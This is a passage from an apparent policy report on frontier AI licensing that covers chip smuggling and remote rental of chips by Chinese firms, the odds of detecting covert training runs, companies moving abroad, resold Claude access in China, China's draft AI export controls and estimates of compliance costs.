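Customs records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 100,000 chips at the same price. Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as one country recording where goods were made and the other where they went next, but a gap this large fits the other evidence of smuggling.

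If these estimates are roughly right, enough chips have got past border controls for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which needs about 5% of the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. Gathering that many chips in one place would be harder than smuggling them in, since smuggled chips go to many buyers.

Smuggling is good evidence that chips cross borders illegally, but much weaker evidence that a developer can train a frontier model in secret. The Chinese laboratories using smuggled chips are not hiding from their own government, and several of them publish their models for anyone to download. A company evading its own country's licensing regime would have to conceal its building, electricity supply and employees as well as its chips.

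American policy on chip exports has not been consistently strict. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which allowed case-by-case approval of some chip sales to China that officials had previously expected to refuse. If China can buy more chips lawfully, its progress in AI is weaker evidence of how much smuggling occurs.

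### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can rent a chip in a foreign data centre and use it over the internet without importing it. China's remote access to foreign chips was equivalent to about a million H100s in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised by the Russian technology site ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026).

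ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's total computing power. One adds up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggled chips and rented Western capacity to get about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other works backwards from how much AI Chinese companies and consumers seem to use, and arrives at 2.8 million. The second estimate was made with knowledge of the first and admittedly involves a good deal of guesswork, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Even so, renting computing power abroad is probably at least as important to China as smuggling chips.

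Renting chips remotely was mostly a legal grey area rather than a black market, because the chips stayed in countries that could lawfully receive them and American export law had long treated remote use differently from delivery. On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule, effective four days later, to stop companies from using rentals to get round the chip controls.

The new rule controls chips rather than each session on a rented computer, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm briefing. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those countries. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their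 owner later transfers them or changes their use.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s. With that many chips, a developer could do 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a quarter of the European threshold for systemic risk. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years.

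A company cannot avoid the limit by spreading its work over several connected sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work through a network. Operators that already exceeded the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster also expects disputes over earlier rentals, because the rule contains "contestable" assertions about their legality.

Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had decided these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The US rule that tightened these chip controls also formally repealed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category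 for model weights.

### Megaspeed and the timing of the rule

The rule appeared during a scandal at Nvidia, described in *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026). On 29 October, the New York Times reported that American intelligence sources suspected Alice Huang, the former head of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, of steering advanced chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, resigned on 12 November after confirming an affair and returned on 23 November.

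Megaspeed became an Nvidia customer in 2023. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies, enough for as many as 400,000 chips at $30,000 each. Nobody has publicly established how many of Megaspeed's chips reached China, if any did. The company denies wrongdoing and says that Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026).

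The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other entities on its trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). This standard let officials act without proving that any chips had gone to China.

If the allegations are true, a large customer diverted chips for years before the government acted. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country did not want companies to abuse it but could not investigate everything that happened after chips left for other countries. A licensing authority that relied on chip sales to find secret training runs would face the same difficulty, and might not learn that chips were missing until the developer had finished training.

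### China's compute gap

Despite this leakage, China still has much less computing power than the United States. The Huawei campus that Cottier and Bye examined is one of the largest AI sites in China, and only two others they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed it. Yet it has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Colossus 2 therefore holds the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. At the rate in the first table, all of Colossus 2 could do about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, while the Huawei campus could do 2.5 × 10^26.

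China has plenty of electricity, so the gap comes from a shortage of chips. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and each has about three quarters of the computing power of an Nvidia H100. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. They think export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up, partly because China cannot buy the best chipmaking equipment.

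A covert project would find chip-making the hardest part of the supply chain to replace. Smugglers can move finished chips, but a new chip factory needs specialised machines from a few suppliers and years of experience. Even Huawei, with strong government support and a large domestic market, has not caught up with the leading chipmakers. A private group could not make its own frontier chips in secret, so it would have to buy, rent or steal them.

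Comparing the two largest sites exaggerates China's disadvantage in one respect, because a Chinese developer can rent foreign chips or use several domestic sites, and SpaceX does not have to devote all of Colossus 2 to one training run. The gap in size between actual training runs may be larger or smaller than the gap between the sites.

### Better algorithms

A training run that needs 32,000 chips now will need fewer later. Researchers find better ways to arrange a model, choose its data and adjust its weights, so the same ability takes less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of a each year, then after t years a developer needs

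C(t) = C(0) / a^t.

If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Its developer would need 3,600 H100-class chips instead of 32,000, and about 5 megawatts of power instead of 45.

Kembery cites research by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the efficiency of language models doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 13 months. The difference matters a great deal over two years:

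| Efficiency doubles every | Compute after two years for a model that takes 10^26 now | Chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 months | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1,400 |
| 8.4 months | 1.4 × 10^25 | 4,400 |
| 13 months | 2.8 × 10^25 | 8,900 |

The run would fall below the European threshold and fit in a small data centre at the fastest rate, but would still be a large industrial project at the slowest. These estimates date from 2024. Kembery thought progress could speed up, lowering the barrier faster, if frontier models began to automate AI research.

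The cost of training a model with a given level of ability can fall faster than the computing power needed, because chips improve too. Kembery also cites a CNAS projection that this cost would fall to a thousandth of its starting level after five years, dropping by about three quarters each year. At that rate, training a model as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car by 2029.

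But a covert developer benefits from better algorithms only if it knows them. The leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so others may not learn of an improvement until months or years later. The companies also use each improvement themselves, usually together with more chips. Better algorithms make it easier to reach a fixed level of ability but do not necessarily help a small project catch up.

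### Training compute as a measure of ability

As the compute needed to reach a given ability falls, a threshold meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall each year, and will eventually cover many ordinary developers. A threshold meant to cover only the leading companies has to rise as they build larger models, so a model that would once have counted as frontier can escape the rule without becoming any safer.

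A threshold also misses improvements made outside pretraining, the main training run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that almost every major AI regulation assumed that new abilities came chiefly from ever larger pretraining runs. By early 2025, reports suggested that the returns from pretraining were diminishing, while "reasoning" models were improving by using more compute on each answer.

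Caputo worried that more companies could then build frontier models and that regulators could no longer predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run. Chip controls would become somewhat less effective for the same reason. Caputo noted that experts disagreed about whether pretraining had reached a limit. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has continued to grow by about 2.5 times a year, but this does not settle the question because companies also need chips to run their models.

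Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that building on an existing model can reduce the training compute a developer needs by up to about ten times. They also estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer can usually make up for using about 100 times less in training. They warn that these figures come from experiments designed for other purposes.

The second saving makes a model more expensive to run. A model that needs 1,000 times more compute per answer would be impractical as a public chatbot, since every user would add to the cost. It could still suit someone who wanted a few very valuable answers, such as a government looking for flaws in an enemy's software. A threshold based on training compute is therefore more likely to miss a small, dangerous project than a large commercial one.

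Pistillo and Villalobos would keep compute thresholds but count more kinds of compute towards them, including substantial fine-tuning and the compute behind any model that the developer reused. Caputo would also monitor other factors, such as data, the chips used to run models and new algorithms. Either approach would catch more projects, but both require developers to tell the regulator more about how they work, which a developer who is hiding will not do.

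### Training in many places at once

Distributed training splits a run between sites that may be far apart. The main obstacle is the time it takes to send data between them. A model with 100 billion parameters produces about 200 gigabytes of adjustments at two bytes per parameter, which take 160 seconds to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If a run has 100,000 steps and the sites exchange adjustments after each one, they will spend 185 days sending data. If each site trains independently for 100 steps between exchanges, this falls to less than two days.

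Methods that let computers exchange data less often have made distributed training practical, at least for smaller models. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers in several countries. By the usual estimate, this took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Later public projects have been larger, but even a run 100 times the size of Prime Intellect's would use only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixteenth of 10^26.

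Volunteers with gaming computers, whom Howard had in mind, are therefore still a long way from training frontier models. A wealthy company or government with several data centres is a more serious possibility. It could divide 32,000 chips among ten sites, each with about 3,200 chips and a 4.5-megawatt power supply, and no single site would look unusual from above.

Splitting a training run across several sites would not reduce the number of chips needed, and it would require more buildings, more staff and a lot of data traffic between the sites. Distributed training mainly helps developers evade a regulator who looks for large buildings, and helps much less against one who tracks chip purchases. This is probably why the American rule counts connected data centres together.

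### The chance of being found

A secret project can leave evidence in its chip purchases, electricity use, buildings, network traffic and staff behaviour. Checking all five may work well even if no single check does. If each sign had an independent 20% chance of exposing the project in a given year, the chance of discovery that year would be 67% (1 − 0.8^5). At 5% each, it would be 23%. Both figures are only illustrations, and the signs are not really independent, since a project that is careful about one is likely to be careful about the others.

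The smuggling estimates give a rough idea of how well outsiders can detect smuggled chips. Indictments and press reports document nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about 45% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled. If the true total was 1.6 million, the documented share was about 18%.

Suppose a secret project had to make ten separate illegal purchases. If each had a 45% chance of being discovered, the chance that all ten would go unnoticed would be 0.3% (0.55^10). If each had an 18% chance, it would be 14%. These figures probably make detection look too easy. Large shipments attract more attention than small ones, the same smuggler might handle all ten purchases, and some of the cases were discovered long after the chips had gone. Discovering a purchase also doesn't reveal what the buyer used the chips for.

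Tracking gets harder as production grows. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 1.6% of those chips. New global capacity is doubling every nine months, so if Broadcom's shipments grew at the same rate, the run would need only 0.4% of its quarterly shipments after 18 months.

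A company that already owns a large, lawful cluster has the best chance of hiding a training run. An undeclared run on 32,000 H100-equivalents would use less than 3% of Colossus 2. Satellite images would show the same building and cooling towers, and no chips would be missing. A regulator could find out only from the company's records, its employees or monitoring inside the data centre.

### Arriving late or keeping up

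A secret project with limited compute can still reach today's frontier eventually. How long it takes depends on its share of the leading developers' compute, f, the yearly growth in its own compute, g, and the yearly improvement in algorithms, a. Its delay in years, T, is

T = ln(1/f) / ln(g × a).

The table assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the project learns of each improvement immediately. In the middle column, the project's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with global chip sales. In the last column, it never gets more chips.

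| Project's share of frontier compute | Delay if its compute grows | Delay if its compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 14 months | 2.1 years |
| One fourteenth | 16 months | 2.4 years |
| One hundredth | 27 months | 4.2 years |

An unlicensed project stays the same distance behind if its compute grows as fast as everyone else's, but falls further behind each year if its compute is fixed, even as it improves. A project with a tenth of the compute would take 2.1 years to reach today's frontier. By then, the leading developers would have advanced by a factor of almost 70 in compute and algorithms combined, if they kept up the same pace.

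China provides a rough check on the formula. The Huawei campus has a fourteenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, which implies a delay of 16 months if both grow at the same rate. The actual delay seems to be shorter. The best open models, most of them Chinese, were three to seven months behind in 2026, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Chinese lag may grow to as much as nine months. Rented chips, smuggling and distillation could help explain why Chinese developers are closer than the formula implies. The largest site may also be a poor guide to how much compute each side uses for training.

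These Chinese developers can hire openly, publish papers and use some of the largest data centres in their country. A hidden project would struggle to do any of this and would probably be further behind than they are.

To match the frontier in secret, a project would need either as much compute as the leading companies or much better algorithms. An outsider is unlikely to collect hundreds of thousands of chips without anyone noticing. A much better algorithm is harder to rule out, and chip tracking would not reveal it. But the large companies employ the people most likely to discover one, and they have the chips to make the most of it.

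A delay of one or two years can help if governments and companies use the time to repair software or prepare for misuse. It offers less protection against an ability that stays dangerous however well people prepare, because a project that develops it later could do the same damage.

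## Moving development or access to another country

A developer that could not hide a large training run at home might carry it out openly in a country that requires no licence. This is one kind of jurisdictional arbitrage. People also use the term when a company stays where it is but trains or hosts its models abroad, when a company withholds a product from a strict market, and when users reach a blocked service from inside the country that blocks it.

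| What crosses the border | Example | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025 | Apparently a sale to an American buyer |
| Training or hosting | Chinese developers rent chips in foreign data centres | American limits on chip exports |
| Nothing, because the company withholds the product | Apple and Meta kept AI products out of the EU in 2024 | Competition and data protection rules |
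| The user's requests | Italians in 2023, Chinese programmers more recently | A privacy order in Italy, Anthropic's own restrictions in China |

Developers can move frontier development outside a regulator's jurisdiction by relocating or by training models abroad. Withholding a product only changes where people can buy it, and getting around a block only changes who uses it.

None of the cases in the table involved escaping a frontier licence. America's informal version of such a licence is only six months old, so developers have had little time to leave. The cases are more useful for showing how difficult each kind of move is.

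### A company that moved

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. The company became famous in the spring of 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, according to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). In December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese officials began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 they prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

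荣 describes the Singapore company as a shell for selling Chinese technology to an American giant. On that account, Manus left China to find a buyer, not to avoid AI rules. The move took a few months, but the following year the Chinese government still had enough power over the company to cancel a sale worth at least $2 billion.

### What keeps a frontier developer in place

Manus built its agent on other companies' models, so it had no huge training cluster to move. A frontier developer has such a cluster, and to take its hundreds of thousands of chips abroad, it would need another site with hundreds of megawatts of power.

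A company that gave up its American base to avoid a model licence might also need a licence to export the chips, because it would lose the exception that the American chip rule of November 2026 makes for companies based in the United States.

Moving also takes time. Suppose a licence adds one month to each release, and relocating would set a company back six months. The company would have to release six models after moving to make up the lost time. Some of its researchers would probably refuse to go, and rival companies nearby could hire them. American satellite manufacturers seem to have decided that escaping export controls was not worth the move, and very few of them went abroad because of the controls.

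Capital and customers do less to keep a company in one country, because investors can send money abroad and a company can serve an API from almost anywhere. But governments can interfere with both. China blocked the sale of Manus, and the EU requires companies to follow its rules if they want to serve customers there.

Renting a cluster abroad is cheaper than relocating. Chinese developers already do this on a large scale to get chips they cannot buy at home. An American developer could do the same to avoid a licence that applied only to training in the United States.

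A government could close this gap by licensing the company regardless of where it trains its models. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead of models. They suggest that a developer's total annual spending on AI research or compute could determine whether the rules apply to it. This test would also cover offshore training if the law counted spending worldwide. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American companies develop frontier models, so a regulator could keep track of all of them.

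### Rules that follow the customer

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its copyright duties apply even if the training took place in a country with looser copyright law. A developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would therefore have the same duties as before, unless it also stopped selling in Europe.

Suppose that each year, complying with a rule costs a developer $300 million, moving abroad costs the equivalent of $200 million, and the strict market brings in $2 billion in profit. The table shows the annual cost of each choice in millions of dollars.

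| Developer's choice | Rule tied to the place of training | Rule tied to market access |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and comply | 300 | 300 |
| Move abroad and keep selling | 200 | 500 |
| Stay but leave the market | 2,300 | 2,000 |

This developer will move if the rule depends on where training happens. If the rule depends on market access, moving would waste money, so the developer will comply. A company that earned only $100 million a year in the strict market would leave it instead, because complying would cost three times what it earned there.

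Even very large companies have withheld products from Europe, at least for a while. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU because of a competition law, and they reached European iPhones the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-and-text models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so these cases are weak evidence of how companies respond to rules on frontier models.

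A rule tied to market access works well against companies that want to sell in the strict market, but it gives a government little leverage over a foreign developer that publishes its weights for free and earns nothing there. It also misses a company that trains a powerful model abroad and uses it only internally.

### Do strict rules spread?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of European rules beyond Europe. The rules can spread because companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere, or because other governments copy the law. Bradford expects companies to adopt the European standard worldwide only if they cannot easily make a separate version for Europe.

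AI companies can easily offer different products in different countries. Apple delayed its features only in Europe, and Anthropic blocks whole countries from using Claude. The benefits of safety testing are harder to confine to one market. If a developer tests a model against deliberate attacks to satisfy the European Commission and fixes the flaws it finds, customers elsewhere who use the same model also benefit. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for testing than for rules about particular features.

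There is little sign that other governments are copying the European law, which sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, used 10^26, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. The draft of China's new export controls also uses 10^26, so if a foreign threshold influenced it, the American one is more likely than the European. The White House rejected mandatory licensing in its June 2026 order.

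Countries with smaller AI industries may be more inclined to follow Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security, like the one in the AI Act, recur across the countries it surveyed. This is weak evidence of copying, because most governments would want to exempt their own armed forces even if Europe had not done so first.

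### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI had responded to its complaints. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to study how losing ChatGPT affected programmers. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records the time of every public action, so they could compare Italians with programmers in neighbouring countries:

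effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before).

The second bracket removes anything that affected all the countries at once, such as people winding down before Easter.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), used data on more than 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France. Before the ban, programmers who listed an employer or other organisation had about a 2.4% chance of releasing a piece of software on a given day. Among the Italians, that chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, or half, in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Broader measures of their output showed no clear change, and neither did the output of programmers who listed no organisation.

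A year later they replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a larger study of over 36,000 people that added Spain to the comparison. They found no significant effect on output overall, although Italians closed slightly fewer "issues", which are logged bugs or tasks.

People with newer GitHub accounts produced more after the ban. About 23% of them produced something on an average day, and the ban raised this share by about two percentage points. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been distracting less experienced programmers or giving them faulty code that they failed to recognise. However, an account's age is a crude measure of experience, and the study covers only four working days before the ban and four after it. The original finding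 that output halved is not a reliable guide to how much a ban on AI would reduce output.

A separate study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that the ban immediately reduced Italian programmers' productivity by 8.7%. According to the study, this could be an underestimate because some of the people counted as banned may have kept using ChatGPT. If a quarter of the group did so and lost no productivity, the drop for the rest would have been 11.6% (8.7 / 0.75).

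Some Italians looked for a way around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a person's internet traffic appear to come from another country. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's scale, where 100 is a topic's busiest moment. They were back near normal by the end of the week. Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, has hidden entry points called bridges for people whose access is blocked. The number of Italians using bridges rose by about 10% that week, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

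These figures do not measure how many people regained access to ChatGPT. Many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers, so people probably found it easier to get round the ban at home. But getting round it carried little risk, because the authority was pursuing OpenAI and not its customers. In Becker and colleagues' model, the avoidance cost was a few minutes of searching and the expected penalty was close to zero.

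### Resold access in China

Anthropic itself imposes a much longer block on Chinese users of Claude, who need a foreign phone number and payment card. Since September 2025 it has also refused to serve companies more than half owned by firms based in unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a photo identity document and a live selfie.

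Qian found in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that each new check had led to a business that helped people evade it. Resellers known as "transfer stations" accept requests from customers in China and pass them to Anthropic through servers abroad. Their customers include professors, students, hobbyists and companies.

Some resellers charge as little as a tenth of Anthropic's official price. They keep their costs down by exploiting free trials and discounts, and some use accounts bought with stolen credit cards. Willison (2026) describes a second investigation, by Matt Lenhard, which reported similar methods and found that most of the reselling seemed to be in China.

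These customers could lawfully use cheap Chinese models, so their preference for Claude suggests they think it is better, but it does not show that they would pay full price. Some people would probably buy from a reseller at a 90% discount even if Anthropic served China.

Customers also cannot be sure what they are buying. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center, who found that many had substituted other models. A service sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the real model scored 84%. Some resellers may even be selling Chinese models as American ones. If so, China is getting less access to American models than the size of the trade suggests.

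Resellers can keep a copy of everything that passes through their servers. Chinese programmers told Qian that some resellers sell these records as training data, which would help other developers imitate Claude. Nobody has verified how common this is. American officials and Anthropic have blamed Chinese laboratories for large-scale copying through false accounts, including one network of more than 20,000 accounts. Qian thinks the officials and Anthropic have mistaken part of a much broader consumer market for a campaign by a few laboratories.

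This trade would weaken a licence that required developers to monitor their customers. Anthropic sees the reseller instead of the person asking the question, and if it closes a reseller's accounts, the reseller can be back in business within hours. Someone planning an attack could split up a dangerous request and send the parts through several resellers, so that each part looked harmless. But the model would still come from a licensed company that the regulator could inspect, so resale undermines the supervision of users without moving frontier development elsewhere.

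Transfer stations are technically illegal in China too, because AI services there must register and undergo a security assessment. But the Chinese government has shown little interest in closing the small ones, so Anthropic has to enforce its block without help from the only government that could easily find the sellers.

### China's draft export controls

China is more concerned about losing its own technology. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November, and exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared.

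According to 荣, exporting a model's core technology would require permission if the model met any one of three conditions:

1. Its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP of computation.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Models trained on certain sensitive data would also need permission. The draft would ban exports of models trained on the state's key data and of advanced agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives a similar list.

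Foreigners could still use a restricted model. China's commerce ministry said in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) that access through an API, website or app would not count as exporting the technology. A company would need permission to transfer the technology itself, for example by selling the rights to it or installing the model on a foreign customer's servers. The American order of June 2026 did almost the opposite by cutting off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models whose weights they had never received.

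Technology that is already public would be exempt. The exemption would cover Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is well over the size limit but which anyone can download, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is below the limit and ranks in the top ten. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters, would not be exempt.

A developer that wanted to publish a restricted model for the first time would get an automatic licence, which the ministry expects to issue almost as soon as the developer applies. A Chinese company would need officials to approve the export if it wanted to install a closed model on a foreign bank's own servers. If it published the weights instead, it would need only the automatic licence, and the bank could install the model itself. The controls might therefore encourage some developers to release weights they would otherwise have kept private.

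The draft is much stricter about moves like Manus's. 荣 reports that it would cover changes of corporate control involving foreigners, and that separate rules on foreign investment by Chinese companies took effect on 1 July. But companies that stay Chinese would get automatic licences to run their own computing centres abroad, so China would let its developers train in other countries while making it harder for them to leave China.

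Beijing has considered going further. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If China did that and also stopped releasing new open weights, it would remove many of the lawful substitutes that undermine an American licence. The exemptions in the draft suggest that it does not plan to do so.

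### National models

The June order gave other governments a new reason to want their own models. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, called it the first export control to target specific AI models. A hospital or ministry abroad that relied on one of those models would have suddenly lost access to it.

But many national programmes are older than the order. India approved a national AI programme in March 2024. South Korea chose five teams to build Korean models in August 2025, and a month later Switzerland's public universities released Apertus, an open model trained in many languages. These governments wanted models that worked well in local languages and didn't depend on foreign companies. An American licence may have strengthened those motives but did not create them.

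The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, roughly a sixteenth of 10^26. Programmes of this size can give a country a useful substitute model for everyday work, but they do not move frontier development there. A government that has paid for its own model may be reluctant to deny that model a licence.

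### Recognising each other's licences

Governments could make it less attractive to shop around for lenient rules through mutual recognition, in which each country accepts licences issued by the others. If three countries each require a safety test that costs $10 million, a developer pays $10 million for one test instead of $30 million for three. This saving may also matter within the United States. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states could measure training compute differently, so the same model might have to follow the rules in one state but not in another.

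Mutual recognition can also weaken the rules. If one of the three countries offers a superficial test for $2 million, every developer has a reason to apply there, and the other two have agreed to accept the result. The countries need a common minimum standard and a way to check that each applies it.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation to do this checking, modelled on existing bodies for aviation, shipping and money-laundering controls. It would certify countries, while national regulators continued to supervise the companies. One advantage is that governments would not have to let foreign inspectors into their leading laboratories, where the inspectors might learn trade secrets or how to build dangerous models.

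Countries that joined would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Enforcing such bans is usually a problem because each government would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues propose eventually making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading freely with outsiders would risk losing its own certificate.

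The import ban would be hard to enforce. Officials could block an uncertified chatbot, but they could not tell whether an engineer had used one to design a car part. The resale trade in China shows that even paying customers may not know which model they are using. Refusing to sell chips is more practical, because few companies make them and a training cluster needs many.

The strength of the threat of trade restrictions also depends on which countries join. A country that sells 60% of its exports to members has a strong reason to seek certification, while one that sells them 5% may prefer to attract AI companies with lighter rules. If the United States or China stayed out, members would have to either restrict trade with one of the world's largest economies or exempt it and defeat the purpose. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group and expanding it, though a small group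 has less leverage over outsiders.

The scheme covers only civilian AI. It would not apply to a developer whose frontier project came under a defence ministry, and governments often keep their rules for military AI secret.

### Would foreign rivals have grown anyway?

A foreign competitor may grow after a country introduces a licence for reasons unrelated to the licence. Comparing the country with similar ones that have no licence, as the Italian study suggests, is a better test of the licence's effect than timing alone. For example, if foreign models' share of use rose from 10% to 25% in the licensing country and from 10% to 21% in the others, the licence would account for about 4 of the 15 percentage points.

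This comparison works for a European rule because American models remain available elsewhere on the old terms. It works less well for an American licence, which would delay the same models everywhere and leave no unaffected country to compare. Researchers would have to rely on trends from before the licence, as they did for American satellites. The satellites' market share had begun to fall before the stricter export rules could have affected many orders.

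Those trends are clear for Chinese AI. AsiaOne dates the rise of Chinese models abroad to the release of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, and attributes it to lower prices and better performance. Chinese models already accounted for at least 30% of American companies' use on OpenRouter by February 2026, four months before the executive order. Most of their growth so far would therefore have happened without American licensing.

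A licence could still help a rival grow faster if that rival is ready to supply what the licensed companies no longer can, as American limits on encryption did for the German company Brokat. An AI licence that only delayed the best models by a few weeks would help Chinese developers less than one that permanently removed a feature that Chinese models already had.

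## What a licence costs a developer and how its design changes the choice

The fee is likely to be the smallest burden that a frontier licence places on a developer. The developer also has to pay for testing and paperwork, wait for a decision, plan without knowing what it will be, and perhaps give up features that the regulator dislikes. Together these make up the licence burden, L, and the regulator controls most of them through the design of the licence.

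### Testing and paperwork

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act would cost the developer of a general-purpose model. The think tank assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would test each model for at least three months. It added the cost of outside evaluators, technical documentation and a quality management system.

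| Training compute (FLOP) | Compliance cost | Total investment in the model | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €0.8 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €1.0 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €1.0 million | €457 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1.4 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society, which was arguing for stricter rules at the time, called these assumptions conservative. But it did not estimate the cost of delay or of protecting a model from theft, and the final Act differs from the draft.

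The shares also look small partly because the total investment includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4's training run alone at $41 million. Compliance would have cost between 2% and 3% of that amount.

That share should shrink as models become more expensive. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. A compliance bill of $1.5 million would be 0.15% of $1 billion.

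Estimates for the American state laws are rougher. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used several AI models to estimate how long a frontier company would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At about $100 an hour, an official Californian figure for lawyers' wages, the first year would cost between $107,000 and $281,000. These figures show only the rough scale, because they rely on AI-generated guesses about an early version of the bill, which still required regular outside audits.

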